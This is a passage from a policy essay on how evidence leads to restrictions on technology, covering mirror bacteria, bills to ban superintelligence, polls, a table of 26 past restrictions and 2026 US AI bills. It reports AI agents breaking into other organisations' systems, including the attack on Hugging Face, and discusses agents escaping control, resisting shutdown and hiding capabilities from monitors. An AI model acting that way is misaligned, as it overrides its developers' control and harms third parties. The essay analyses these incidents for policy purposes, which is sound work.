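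The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978. Researchers had found that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* did not readily colonise the human gut. In another experiment, they inserted DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that it was far less infectious than the virus itself. Nobody had fallen ill from the new techniques. By the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by altered bacteria.

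Berg and his colleagues had asked for a pause while people assessed the danger, and the NIH relaxed its rules when the evidence was reassuring. The temporary ban in the food additive example was meant to work the same way. The feared epidemic never came, but that does not by itself show that the pause was a mistake. Restricting this research was unusually easy because the scientists who made the prediction could stop the experiments themselves, and a single agency could impose conditions on most of their American colleagues.

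### Mirror life: a danger nobody can safely test

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and DNA, and a few biologists hoped to eventually build a whole bacterium from such molecules.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules and might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. Viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not harm it either. If it escaped and found enough to eat, it could spread unchecked and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists thought making one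 would take at least another decade.

The evidence is indirect. Enzymes break down mirror proteins poorly, and some experiments suggest that such proteins provoke weaker immune responses. A mirror bacterium might starve because it could not digest much of what ordinary bacteria eat. The group replied that some common nutrients have no left- or right-handed form and that scientists could engineer a bacterium to live on them. Conclusive evidence would require making the organism, which the group wants to prevent.

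Some of the scientists who signed the warning had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal. Researchers discussed possible limits at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary moratorium. But at the end of 2025, no country was known to have a law specifically against making mirror organisms. The Biological Weapons Convention would prohibit making one as a weapon, and general laboratory safety rules might apply to some experiments, but restraint is otherwise voluntary.

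That restraint has been easy so far because nobody sells or needs mirror bacteria. The main disagreement is over where a ban should begin. Mirror molecules could become long-lasting medicines, and chemists who study them do not want a rule against mirror organisms to stop their work.

### Forecasts of uncontrollable AI

In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (quoted in NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said more than 1,000 scientists had signed it. That many signatures make it harder to dismiss the worry as one person's opinion, as some did with Jacob Coxon's warning in September, but they do not show what share of AI researchers agree. Unlike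 Berg and his colleagues, who could stop their own experiments, an employee can only resign or ask the company to stop.

In September Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would take over AI research and build better systems that do the research even faster. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could carry out research projects that take people months, according to Exame's report on the paper, *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years*.

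Faster research would not guarantee an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and work twice as fast after each improvement. The next improvement will arrive sooner only if it takes less than twice as much work as the last one. If it takes three times as much, progress will slow down. A shortage of computing power could also slow progress. Nobody knows which of these conditions will apply, and the length of the tasks that AI can do today is not enough to predict this.

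On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a proposal to ban superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the bill on 23 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would permanently ban AI systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and courts could dissolve companies that broke it. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill.

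Sanders's office cited incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). These real incidents show that developers can lose control of a model during a test, but not that a model could defeat every attempt to stop it, which is the harm the permanent ban is meant to prevent.

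The bill's target is much less clearly defined than a laser designed to blind. According to a summary quoted by MeriTalk, superintelligence would include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI's president has suggested that the company's Astra model may already be an artificial general intelligence, a term often used for AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Companies and the new department could therefore disagree from the first day about whether the ban covers products already on sale.

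### Objections to acting on AI forecasts

Critics object that nobody can establish how likely the catastrophe is. According to the Associated Press, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replies that the companies admit there is a good chance that superintelligence would end human life, and he compares building it to Russian roulette. An executive's estimate is still an opinion, but if a catastrophe would be about 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken ban, the calculation used for the food additive favours a ban whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds roughly 0.1%.

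Used alone, that calculation would justify restricting almost any technology, because someone can imagine a catastrophe for almost any of them. A sensible limit is to ask which steps in the prediction have supporting evidence. For lasers, the injury was certain, and the only doubt was whether they would be used in war. For AI, there is evidence that agents can evade restrictions and cooperate in an attack, but much less evidence that they could keep control of computers and weapons while people tried to take it back.

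A ban could also prevent major benefits. Most respondents to a CBS poll thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. The permanent ban would rule out any discoveries that only a superintelligence could make. The pause would give up less if it were short, but its length would depend on how quickly Congress could set up a department and the department could write rules. Supporters can reply that existing models would remain useful in the meantime, as ordinary lasers did after 1995.

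President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. The bill would require the government to seek international agreements and use export controls against foreign development, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The laser case gives this approach some support, since Perry changed American policy more than three weeks before China said it was ready to negotiate. But Perry gave up a minor weapon, whereas both governments regard AI as a source of economic and military power.

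Verification is another difficulty. In 1995 several governments refused to ban the production of blinding lasers because checking compliance would require intrusive inspections. A ban on developing superintelligence would have to cover production, because the danger might begin before anyone used the system. Training the largest models requires huge numbers of chips, which are easier to track than lasers that attach to rifles. But tracking chips would not show what a company was training on them, so inspectors would still need access to its data centres.

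### What polls can predict

The public is more worried about AI than Congress's record suggests. In the September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% found it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

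This opinion predates the attack on Hugging Face. Months earlier, in February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The two surveys offered different answers, so their figures are only roughly comparable. In 2023, 72% of voters in a survey for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, wanted to slow AI down, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Another of the institute's surveys that year found that 63% wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. Despite such majorities over three years, Congress passed no law on the subject.

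In a 2014 paper, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared opinion polls on 1,779 proposed US policy changes with what the government later did. When about 80% of the public supported a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time, compared with about 30% for changes with a narrow majority. These are averages for all kinds of policy between 1981 and 2002, so they are only a rough guide to AI policy.

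Polls also don't show what people would give up for a policy. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), the same Americans who want AI to slow down think their country must develop it faster than China, and very few want to stop it completely. A senator could cite that survey to argue for compulsory safety checks, but it gives much less support to a permanent ban. Voters have not clearly rewarded either party for its position, since about four in ten told AP-NORC they trusted neither on AI.

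## Which conditions recur across the cases

Public concern alone has not produced a federal law slowing AI, and in other fields governments ignored strong evidence for decades. Several researchers have compared past cases to find out what else a restriction requires.

### What earlier comparisons found

The European Environment Agency's 2001 report on early warnings covers 14 hazards, including asbestos, CFCs, radiation and overfishing. Experts on each hazard worked out when the first credible warning appeared, what officials did about it and what the consequences of the delay were. The editors drew 12 lessons, including that governments should fund long-term monitoring, compare a product with its alternatives, keep regulators independent, and avoid "paralysis by analysis" when there are reasonable grounds for concern.

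In the preface to the European Environment Agency's first volume of cases, its director, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, wrote that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. Particular companies must soon pay a definite cost for prevention, whereas the harm from doing nothing is harder to define, comes later and falls on many people. The second volume, published in 2013, included cases such as leaded petrol and DDT. Its editors blamed delay on the novelty of the hazards, opposition from companies and established scientists, and institutions that favoured the status quo.

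Both volumes mostly cover warnings that governments neglected, which leaves few heeded warnings for comparison and limits what readers can infer about causes. Companies also opposed many restrictions that governments did adopt, so opposition alone cannot explain the failures to act.

An AI governance newsletter has compared cases with different outcomes: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, with Fukushima as a brief contrast. It concludes that a shock is more likely to lead to an international agreement under five conditions:

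- An existing institution can bring governments together and draft a text.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments' political interests point the same way.
- A technical or legal solution is available.

COVID-19 harmed every country, and the World Health Organization already existed. But governments disputed the origin of the virus and put their own citizens first. They took more than three years to negotiate the pandemic agreement of 2025, which has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. The newsletter sensibly presents its conditions as a rough guide, because with five conditions and about as many cases, a researcher can explain almost any failure by pointing to whichever condition was missing.

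AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* compares nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the planet artificially) and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It finds that social norms can be a strong restraint, especially when regulators enforce them. A regulator takes the blame for approving something harmful but gets little credit for approving something useful. The main reason to doubt this finding is that nobody may have been able to keep the profits from these technologies, in which case the incentive to pursue them was weaker than it looks.

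*Efficacy of AI activism* estimates how much protests contributed to restraint in six cases. Its author thinks protests made Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops 30 to 50 percentage points more likely. The estimates are guesses by someone who has taken part in AI protests and spent a few hours researching each case. Maas, a legal scholar, has listed about 160 possible cases in which people delayed, limited or abandoned a technology. The list suggests that restraint is less rare than famous inventions make it seem, but many of the cases still need checking, and some involved no binding rule.

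Only a few researchers have avoided relying on famous cases. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, compiled a list of 2,878 risks and chose 100 at random. They compared how strictly Europe and the United States regulated each risk from 1970 to 2004 and found no significant difference on average, although Europe had become slightly stricter since about 1990. Coad, Biggi and Giuliani (2021) recorded when countries banned leaded petrol, asbestos, DDT and other threats, and found that countries responded inconsistently to different threats.

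National temperament is therefore a poor explanation. Wiener and Rogers (2002) concluded in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe* that the context of each risk matters more than broad differences between the two systems.

### Twenty-six attempts at restriction

The table covers 26 attempts to restrict a technology. The first 18 produced a binding rule and the last eight did not. The entries follow these rules:

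- Years: the time from the first evidence that outsiders could check to the adoption of the rule. A plus sign means there was still no rule in early December 2026.
- Attribution: "yes" if few experts disputed how the technology caused the harm, or would cause it, when officials decided.
- Victims: "yes" if the public knew of particular people whom the technology had harmed.
- Substitute: "yes" if another product or method could do the job at bearable cost. "Not needed" means the rule left the product in use, subject to conditions.
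- Power: "yes" if officials could act without a new law or treaty.
- Proposal: "yes" if a draft or close model existed before the event or publication that brought the matter to a head.
- Industry: the position of the main makers or users at the time of the decision, including armies and governments.

| Case | Evidence | Years | Attribution | Victims | Substitute | Power | Proposal | Industry | Scope |
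|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat inspection, US, 1906 | Journalism | Under 1 | Yes | No | Not needed | No | No | Accepted | Packing plants |
| Drug law, US, 1962 | Case reports, journalism | Under 1 | Yes | Yes | Not needed | No | Yes | Opposed | All new medicines |
| Lead in petrol, US, 1973 | Health studies | About 50 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Opposed | Gradual cut |
| CFC spray cans, US, 1978 | Prediction | 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Split | Nonessential sprays |
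| Nuclear emergency plans, US, 1980 | Accident | 1 | Yes | No | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Unclear | All reactors |
| Chernobyl conventions, 1986 | Accident | Under 1 | Yes | Yes | Not needed | No | Yes | Accepted | Warnings and help |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Measurements | 13 | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Split | Main CFCs, halved |
| Breast implants, US, 1992 | Case reports | About 10 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Opposed | Clinical studies only |
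| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Prediction | 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Accepted | One type of weapon |
| Tobacco Act, US, 2009 | Internal documents | 59 | Yes | Yes | Not needed | No | Yes | Split | Ingredients, marketing |
| Phone records, US, 2015 | Internal documents | 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Accepted | One programme |
| Facial recognition, San Francisco, 2019 | Tests | 1 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | City departments |
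| NSO listing, US, 2021 | Journalism | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Opposed | One company |
| Asbestos, US, 2024 | Health studies | 126 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Opposed | Remaining uses |
| Companion chatbots, California, 2025 | Deaths, lawsuits | 1 | No | Yes | Not needed | No | Yes | Unclear | Reminders, referrals |
| Fable 5 order, US, 2026 | Unpublished test | Under 1 | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Opposed | Two models, 18 days |
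| Nudification, EU, 2026 | Records of misuse | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Accepted | One use of AI |
| Rented AI chips, US, 2026 | Journalism | 1 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Some foreign customers |
| Recombinant DNA bills, US, 1970s | Prediction | Never | No | No | Not needed | No | Yes | Opposed | None |
| Asbestos, US, 1989 | Health studies | 91 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Opposed | Mostly struck down |
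| Reactor safety treaty after Fukushima | Accident | 15+ | Yes | Yes | Not needed | No | Yes | Split | None |
| Autonomous weapons treaty | Prediction | 12+ | No | No | No | No | Yes | Opposed | None |
| General spyware law, EU | Journalism | 10+ | Yes | Yes | Not needed | No | Partly | Unclear | None |
| Kids Online Safety Act, US | Internal documents | 5+ | No | Yes | Not needed | No | Yes | Split | None |
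| Ban on mirror bacteria | Prediction | Almost 2 | No | No | Yes | No | No | Accepted | None |
| Frontier model safety law, US | Accident | Under 1 so far | Yes | No | Not needed | No | Yes | Split | None |

Many entries, including the dates, are open to dispute. Kazan-Allen's *Chronology of Asbestos Bans and Restrictions* lists a US ban on spraying asbestos as fireproofing in 1973. Counting to that rule instead of the 2024 ban shortens the interval from 126 years to 75. The entries for proposals are the least reliable, because a draft looks more ready to someone who knows it became law.

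The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Historians are more likely to write about restrictions than about warnings that led to none, so the table's success rate of 18 in 26 is far too high to use as a forecast. Hammitt and colleagues call drawing broad conclusions from convenient or prominent cases "an invitation to bias and error". Nobody has drawn a random sample of published warnings and checked whether each one led to a rule.

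### Testing each condition

Clear attribution was about as common in the cases with a rule (ten of 18) as in those without one (four of eight). The restriction on breast implants is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a rule requires clear attribution. The FDA acted on fears about diseases that the implants probably did not cause, and it could do so because the manufacturers had to prove safety. Attribution matters more when the law places the burden of proof on the regulator, but even then it may not be enough, as the 1991 asbestos ruling showed.

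The public could identify victims in eight of the 18 successful cases and four of the eight others. Identifiable victims probably helped the campaigns for the 1962 drug law and the nudification ban. But governments agreed to cut CFCs even though nobody could identify a person whose skin cancer they had caused, and Congress has not passed the Kids Online Safety Act despite years of campaigning by bereaved parents.

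A substitute matters only when a rule takes something away. Twelve of the 18 rules did so, and a substitute was available in nine of those cases and a partial one in two. The rule on rented AI chips had none, but it is a weaker counterexample than it looks because much of the burden falls on Chinese companies, which have no vote in American elections. A substitute is clearly not enough to bring about a restriction. Chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, but no country is known to have banned the bacteria.

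Outcomes differed most by whether officials already had the legal power to act. They had it in nine cases and produced a rule in eight of them, compared with ten of the 17 cases that needed a new law or treaty. The exception was the first US asbestos ban, which a court mostly struck down. Among the cases that needed new law, the best counterexample is the Chernobyl conventions, two treaties that governments negotiated in five months. Even this difference could be due to chance, since a gap at least as large would appear about one time in eight if legal power had no effect.

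Existing legal power seems most useful against determined opponents. Officials adopted six of the rules over the industry's opposition, and in five of those cases they already had the power to act. The exception is the 1962 drug law, which Congress passed after the thalidomide scandal. Attempts to get new laws or treaties over such opposition failed for recombinant DNA and autonomous weapons.

A proposal already existed in 15 of the 18 successful cases, but also in six of the eight failures, so having one seems almost necessary but far from sufficient. Meat inspection is the counterexample. The bill's sponsor wrote it after *The Jungle* appeared, and Congress passed it within weeks. However, federal inspectors were already working in the plants, so Congress was extending an existing system.

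The newsletter's two remaining conditions, an existing institution and harm that crosses borders, apply mainly to treaties, and the evidence for them is mixed. The same UN nuclear agency handled Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the forum that banned blinding lasers has discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty, so having an institution does not explain why one attempt succeeded and another failed. Harm crossed borders in the Chernobyl and ozone cases, but governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle.

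Deadlines, which the newsletter's list omits, helped to bring about the US law on phone records and the EU's nudification ban. In both cases, opponents also stood to lose if nothing passed. An ordinary conference date puts less pressure on opponents, who can wait for the next conference.

### Fast, broad and lasting rules

Officials adopted eight of the rules within about a year and a half of the first evidence. Five of these left the product in use, and the other three applied only to one city's departments, two AI models and certain foreign customers, respectively. Officials are therefore most likely to respond quickly when a restriction requires little of most people. The drug law is a partial exception because it placed a heavy burden on manufacturers, but Senator Kefauver had begun his hearings almost two years before the thalidomide warnings.

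Rules that removed or sharply limited a widely used product usually took much longer. The limits on lead, breast implants and asbestos, and the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs, came at least ten years after the first evidence. The US ban on CFC spray cans took only four years, but it did not cover other uses. The slow cases all depended on medical or environmental evidence, so the table cannot show whether the rules were slow because they were broad or because the evidence took so long to collect. Severe shocks do not reliably produce broad rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have learned from nuclear history, finds that new technologies can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, but most of these proposals still fail.

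A rule can also pass quickly and achieve little. *Policy Shock*, a book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, describes responses that range from cosmetic changes to stricter standards. The first US steamboat law had no measurable effect on explosions, which puts it near the cosmetic end of that range.

Rules that officials adopt without legislation are easier to withdraw than laws. The order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days, whereas the laws of 1906 and 1962 still shape American food and drug regulation. New evidence can also strengthen or weaken a restriction, and a rule has not failed if it ends because the feared harm was not real. Governments first agreed to halve CFC use, then to phase it out completely after scientists confirmed that CFCs were depleting the ozone layer. The FDA allowed silicone implants back on sale after reassuring studies.

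### Do interests decide?

A sceptic could argue that powerful groups decide which restrictions they will accept, and that evidence only provides an opportunity to adopt them. Large meatpackers accepted inspection when taxpayers agreed to pay for it, and DuPont supported a treaty that would create a market for its new chemicals. American aviation leaders championed the safety law of 1926 because they thought aeroplanes could not reach their full commercial potential without it, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

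A passage quoted in *What does it take to ban a thing?* argues that armies accept bans on weapons they do not need. Poison gas, for example, killed far fewer soldiers in the First World War than shells and machine guns did. The ban on blinding lasers and the failure to ban autonomous weapons also fit this pattern.

Restrictions on very valuable technologies have a poor record. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) recounts that England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but the technology spread anyway. The comparison is loose because England was protecting its trade rather than preventing harm. But none of the 18 rules in the table withdrew a technology of similar economic importance.

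Several technologies were restricted even though companies resisted or stood to lose money. Lead producers and refiners fought the limits on lead in court and lost, and implant makers lost a profitable market. Pesticide companies fiercely attacked Rachel Carson's 1962 book *Silent Spring*. Beyond Toxics' *Chemicals that were once common and are now banned in the US* credits the book with leading to the ban on DDT ten years later. DuPont refused to stop making CFCs until researchers reported ozone loss over the Northern Hemisphere.

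European governments stopped approving new varieties of genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, even though, as *Go mobilize* notes, powerful companies were keen to sell them and expected high profits. Evidence of harm from the crops does not explain the halt either. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) links the change in public opinion to mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved genetically modified crops. Protecting European farmers from American competition may have been another motive, but Wiener and Rogers found that trade protectionism did not fully explain the wider pattern of regulation.

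Interests and evidence are also hard to separate because evidence can change what a company wants, as it did for the meatpackers after *The Jungle* and for asbestos manufacturers after injured workers began to win in court. If a sceptic counts these changes as proof that interests decide, that theory becomes almost impossible to refute, since somebody gains from nearly every rule. The fairest test is a case where companies opposed a restriction to the end, as the lead producers did through the courts.

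## What AI evidence would need to lead to restrictions

No US agency has a general power to suspend an unsafe AI model. The order against Fable 5 in June 2026 relied on export controls, which govern foreigners' access. Several bills drafted in 2026 would create a general suspension power, but they set different legal triggers, so evidence that would justify a suspension under one bill could fall short under another.

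Whatever prompts a restriction, decision-makers need to know what the AI system did or can do, and that it was this system and not another. The evidence should also show how much the system adds to existing tools, how large the harm could be, and whether a narrower measure would prevent it. US regulators lost the benzene and asbestos cases because they lacked such evidence.

### Misuse

Misuse means deliberately using a system to do harm. Police or victims can often document the act, but linking it to a product usually requires the developer's logs, because one chatbot's writing looks much like another's. Grok was an exception because its images appeared under its name.

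Showing that an AI system increased harm is harder than showing that people used it to do harm. Suppose that police collect 2,000 fraudulent letters sent in one month and match 500 of them to a chatbot's logs. Fraudsters evidently wrote those 500 letters with the chatbot, but they might have committed as many frauds without it. If they had sent as many letters before the chatbot existed, and as many recipients had paid, it may only have saved them time. The evidence that the chatbot increased fraud would be much stronger if the number of victims doubled after its release but stayed level in a country where it was unavailable.

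An estimate of the scale of harm should come from a random sample, not a collection of the worst examples, and should count victims or money lost where possible. Legislators would then have to consider whether closing fraudsters' accounts or making the product refuse certain requests would be enough. The EU banned one use of image generators but left the generators on sale. A ban on a whole chatbot would need evidence that narrower measures had failed.

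### Dangerous capabilities

Anyone who tests a model for dangerous abilities should state which version they used and which safeguards were on, because a result obtained with safeguards off is weak evidence of what the public could do with the model. Other experts, preferably in a government laboratory, should be able to repeat the test.

Researchers can measure what the model adds by running a randomised trial, but they need large groups if success is rare. The 2025 biology trial would have needed about 640 people, more than four times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate.

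Police and intelligence agencies may have better evidence than a laboratory of how many people would try to use a model's dangerous ability and how much damage they would do. If a new safeguard blocks nearly all dangerous requests, officials who still want to withdraw the model should explain why the few that get through are intolerable. But if a developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, officials have to decide before the release whether to restrict it, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

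### Loss of control

A developer has lost control of an AI agent if the agent pursues a goal nobody gave it or evades the limits on what it may do. To show this, investigators need the agent's instructions and permissions as well as a record of its actions, since an agent that attacks a website on a tester's orders is following instructions. Linking the actions to a particular model is usually easy because the agent runs on computers its developer controls.

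People break into companies' systems every day, so a break-in by an AI agent is not in itself a new kind of harm. Evidence that nobody ordered the break-in, or that the developer could not stop it, would distinguish it from ordinary hacking. Repeating the agent's task under the same conditions would show whether the behaviour was a fluke.

The scale of the harm depends partly on how often AI agents escape. If a developer runs 300 tests and sees no escapes, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. If customers gave the model 100,000 tasks a day, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 escapes a day. Most might be harmless, so officials would also need to know which systems the agents could reach. After a first escape, it may be enough to cut off the agents' internet access. A second escape after the developer has tightened its controls is much better evidence for restricting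 the model itself.

### Laws that produce evidence

AI companies hold most of this evidence, so outsiders can often prove only what the law makes companies record and disclose. These were the main laws and bills in early December 2026:

| Law or bill | Status | Evidence it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Tests and incident reports for the most capable models |
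| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Enacted, applies from December 2027 | Logs and incident reports |
| California SB 53 | In force | Safety plans, incident reports, insiders' reports |
| California SB 813 | Enacted | Independent assessments of frontier models |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted, register due by January 2029 | Audits by registered auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect in January 2027 | Safety plans, incident reports |
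| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, according to Trahan's office | Independent audits |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Insiders' reports |

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. These reports are useful only if the law's definition of an incident covers the right events. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if somebody is killed or injured, so it leaves out most near misses that could warn of more serious harm.

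IAPP's *A View from DC*, from an association of privacy professionals, calls independent audits the main difference between the Illinois bill and the other state measures. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed auditor, who would report at least every six months. The audits would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Developers would choose and pay their auditors, much as steamboat owners paid their inspectors under the weak law of 1838. The government would have to revoke the licence of an auditor who missed serious failings, but people harmed by a model could sue its auditor only for wilful misconduct.

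**Logs.** Starting in December 2027, the AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. In *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the sponsors of another House bill promise it would preserve forensic records. However, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a company to preserve a model's weights and activity data only after the government had issued an emergency order. By then, the company might have deleted the most useful records. The duty to preserve records should start when the company learns of the incident.

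None of the laws in the table gives independent researchers a general right to examine frontier models. The AI Act lets the Commission test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. A bill in Congress, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would support voluntary reports of flaws, according to Crowell & Moring.

**Protection for insiders.** SB 53 protects employees who warn the authorities or their managers of a serious danger, but only if their job involves assessing or managing such risks. It probably would not have covered Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models and took his warning to the public. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered the AI Act since August 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover employees and contractors throughout the industry,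 but it has been in a House committee since May 2025 without a vote.

An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, summarised in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), included whistleblower protection, but the bill as introduced does not. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls this odd, because the bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially. An employee could therefore report an incident, but the bill would not protect them from being fired for it.

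A federal law could also remove some of the state requirements. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the FRONTIER Act is meant to override on disclosure, audits and incident reports. If Congress spared stronger state laws, as Trahan now proposes, someone would have to decide which laws count as stronger, a problem raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

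### Triggers in the proposals of 2026

| Proposal | What officials would have to show | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | That a serious incident has occurred | Homeland security secretary, with an appeal to a court |
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Commerce secretary, with court review of final orders |
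| Anthropic's draft | A near-term risk of the same size | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Senate draft | That a model is unsafe (no published text) | The government, with a right to challenge it in court |

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. It covers unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage. It also covers incidents that need not injure anyone, such as a system interfering with an order to shut it down, hiding what it can do from its monitors, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The secretary could then order anything from suspending some accounts to a complete shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobedience. The incident must already have happened, so a test like the one that led to the order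 against Fable 5 would not be enough.

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could act before any harm occurs. The risk must be "foreseeable and material" and involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or violent crime without real human oversight, or a model that evades control. The bill excludes information that the public can already get in similar form from sources other than general-purpose AI models. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 would not fit this exclusion because it relied on comparisons with weaker AI models. The company could still argue that the help was "publicly available", a phrase the bill also uses but does not define.

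The FRONTIER Act does not specify how likely a "material" risk must be. Suppose experts think there is a 2% chance that a model will carry out a $5 billion cyberattack within a month. A judge who reasoned like the majority in the lead case might uphold an order, but one who required the harm to be more likely than not would strike it down. Congress could avoid years of litigation by specifying which standard applies.

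The secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days based on a preliminary judgement. A final order would last 90 days and require written findings, with new findings for each renewal. At a hearing, the government would bear the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supported the order. Trahan's revision would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Trahan has not released the revision's full text.

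The Senate negotiators have not settled how much power the government should have. They also disagree about who should run the safety tests, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Officials would have their own evidence if a government laboratory ran the tests, but they would depend on the companies they might need to restrict if developers ran them.

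Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need a judge's order to stop the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this arrangement, since no judge had approved the order against Fable 5, but the draft would also subject Anthropic itself to compulsory outside reviews. Requiring a judge's approval could be a good safeguard regardless of who proposes it, though Anthropic's interest is a reason to compare the draft with the alternatives.

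### The Hugging Face attack as a test case

The draft of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The sponsors cited the attack when they announced the bill on 23 July, but they had not written its trigger with the attack in mind.

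According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill might not cover the attack, because the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers systems offered to third parties, whereas OpenAI was testing an unreleased model.

The second reason is weaker than it sounds. To be a covered company under the bill, a developer must offer a system to third parties and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. OpenAI very probably meets both requirements through models it already sells. A covered system only has to have used more than $100 million worth of computing power in its development. On this reading, the bill covers an unreleased model of that size if its developer already qualifies. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the definition refers to "such technology", so each model must meet the sales and revenue tests separately. Congress could settle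 this by adding the words "including internal use".

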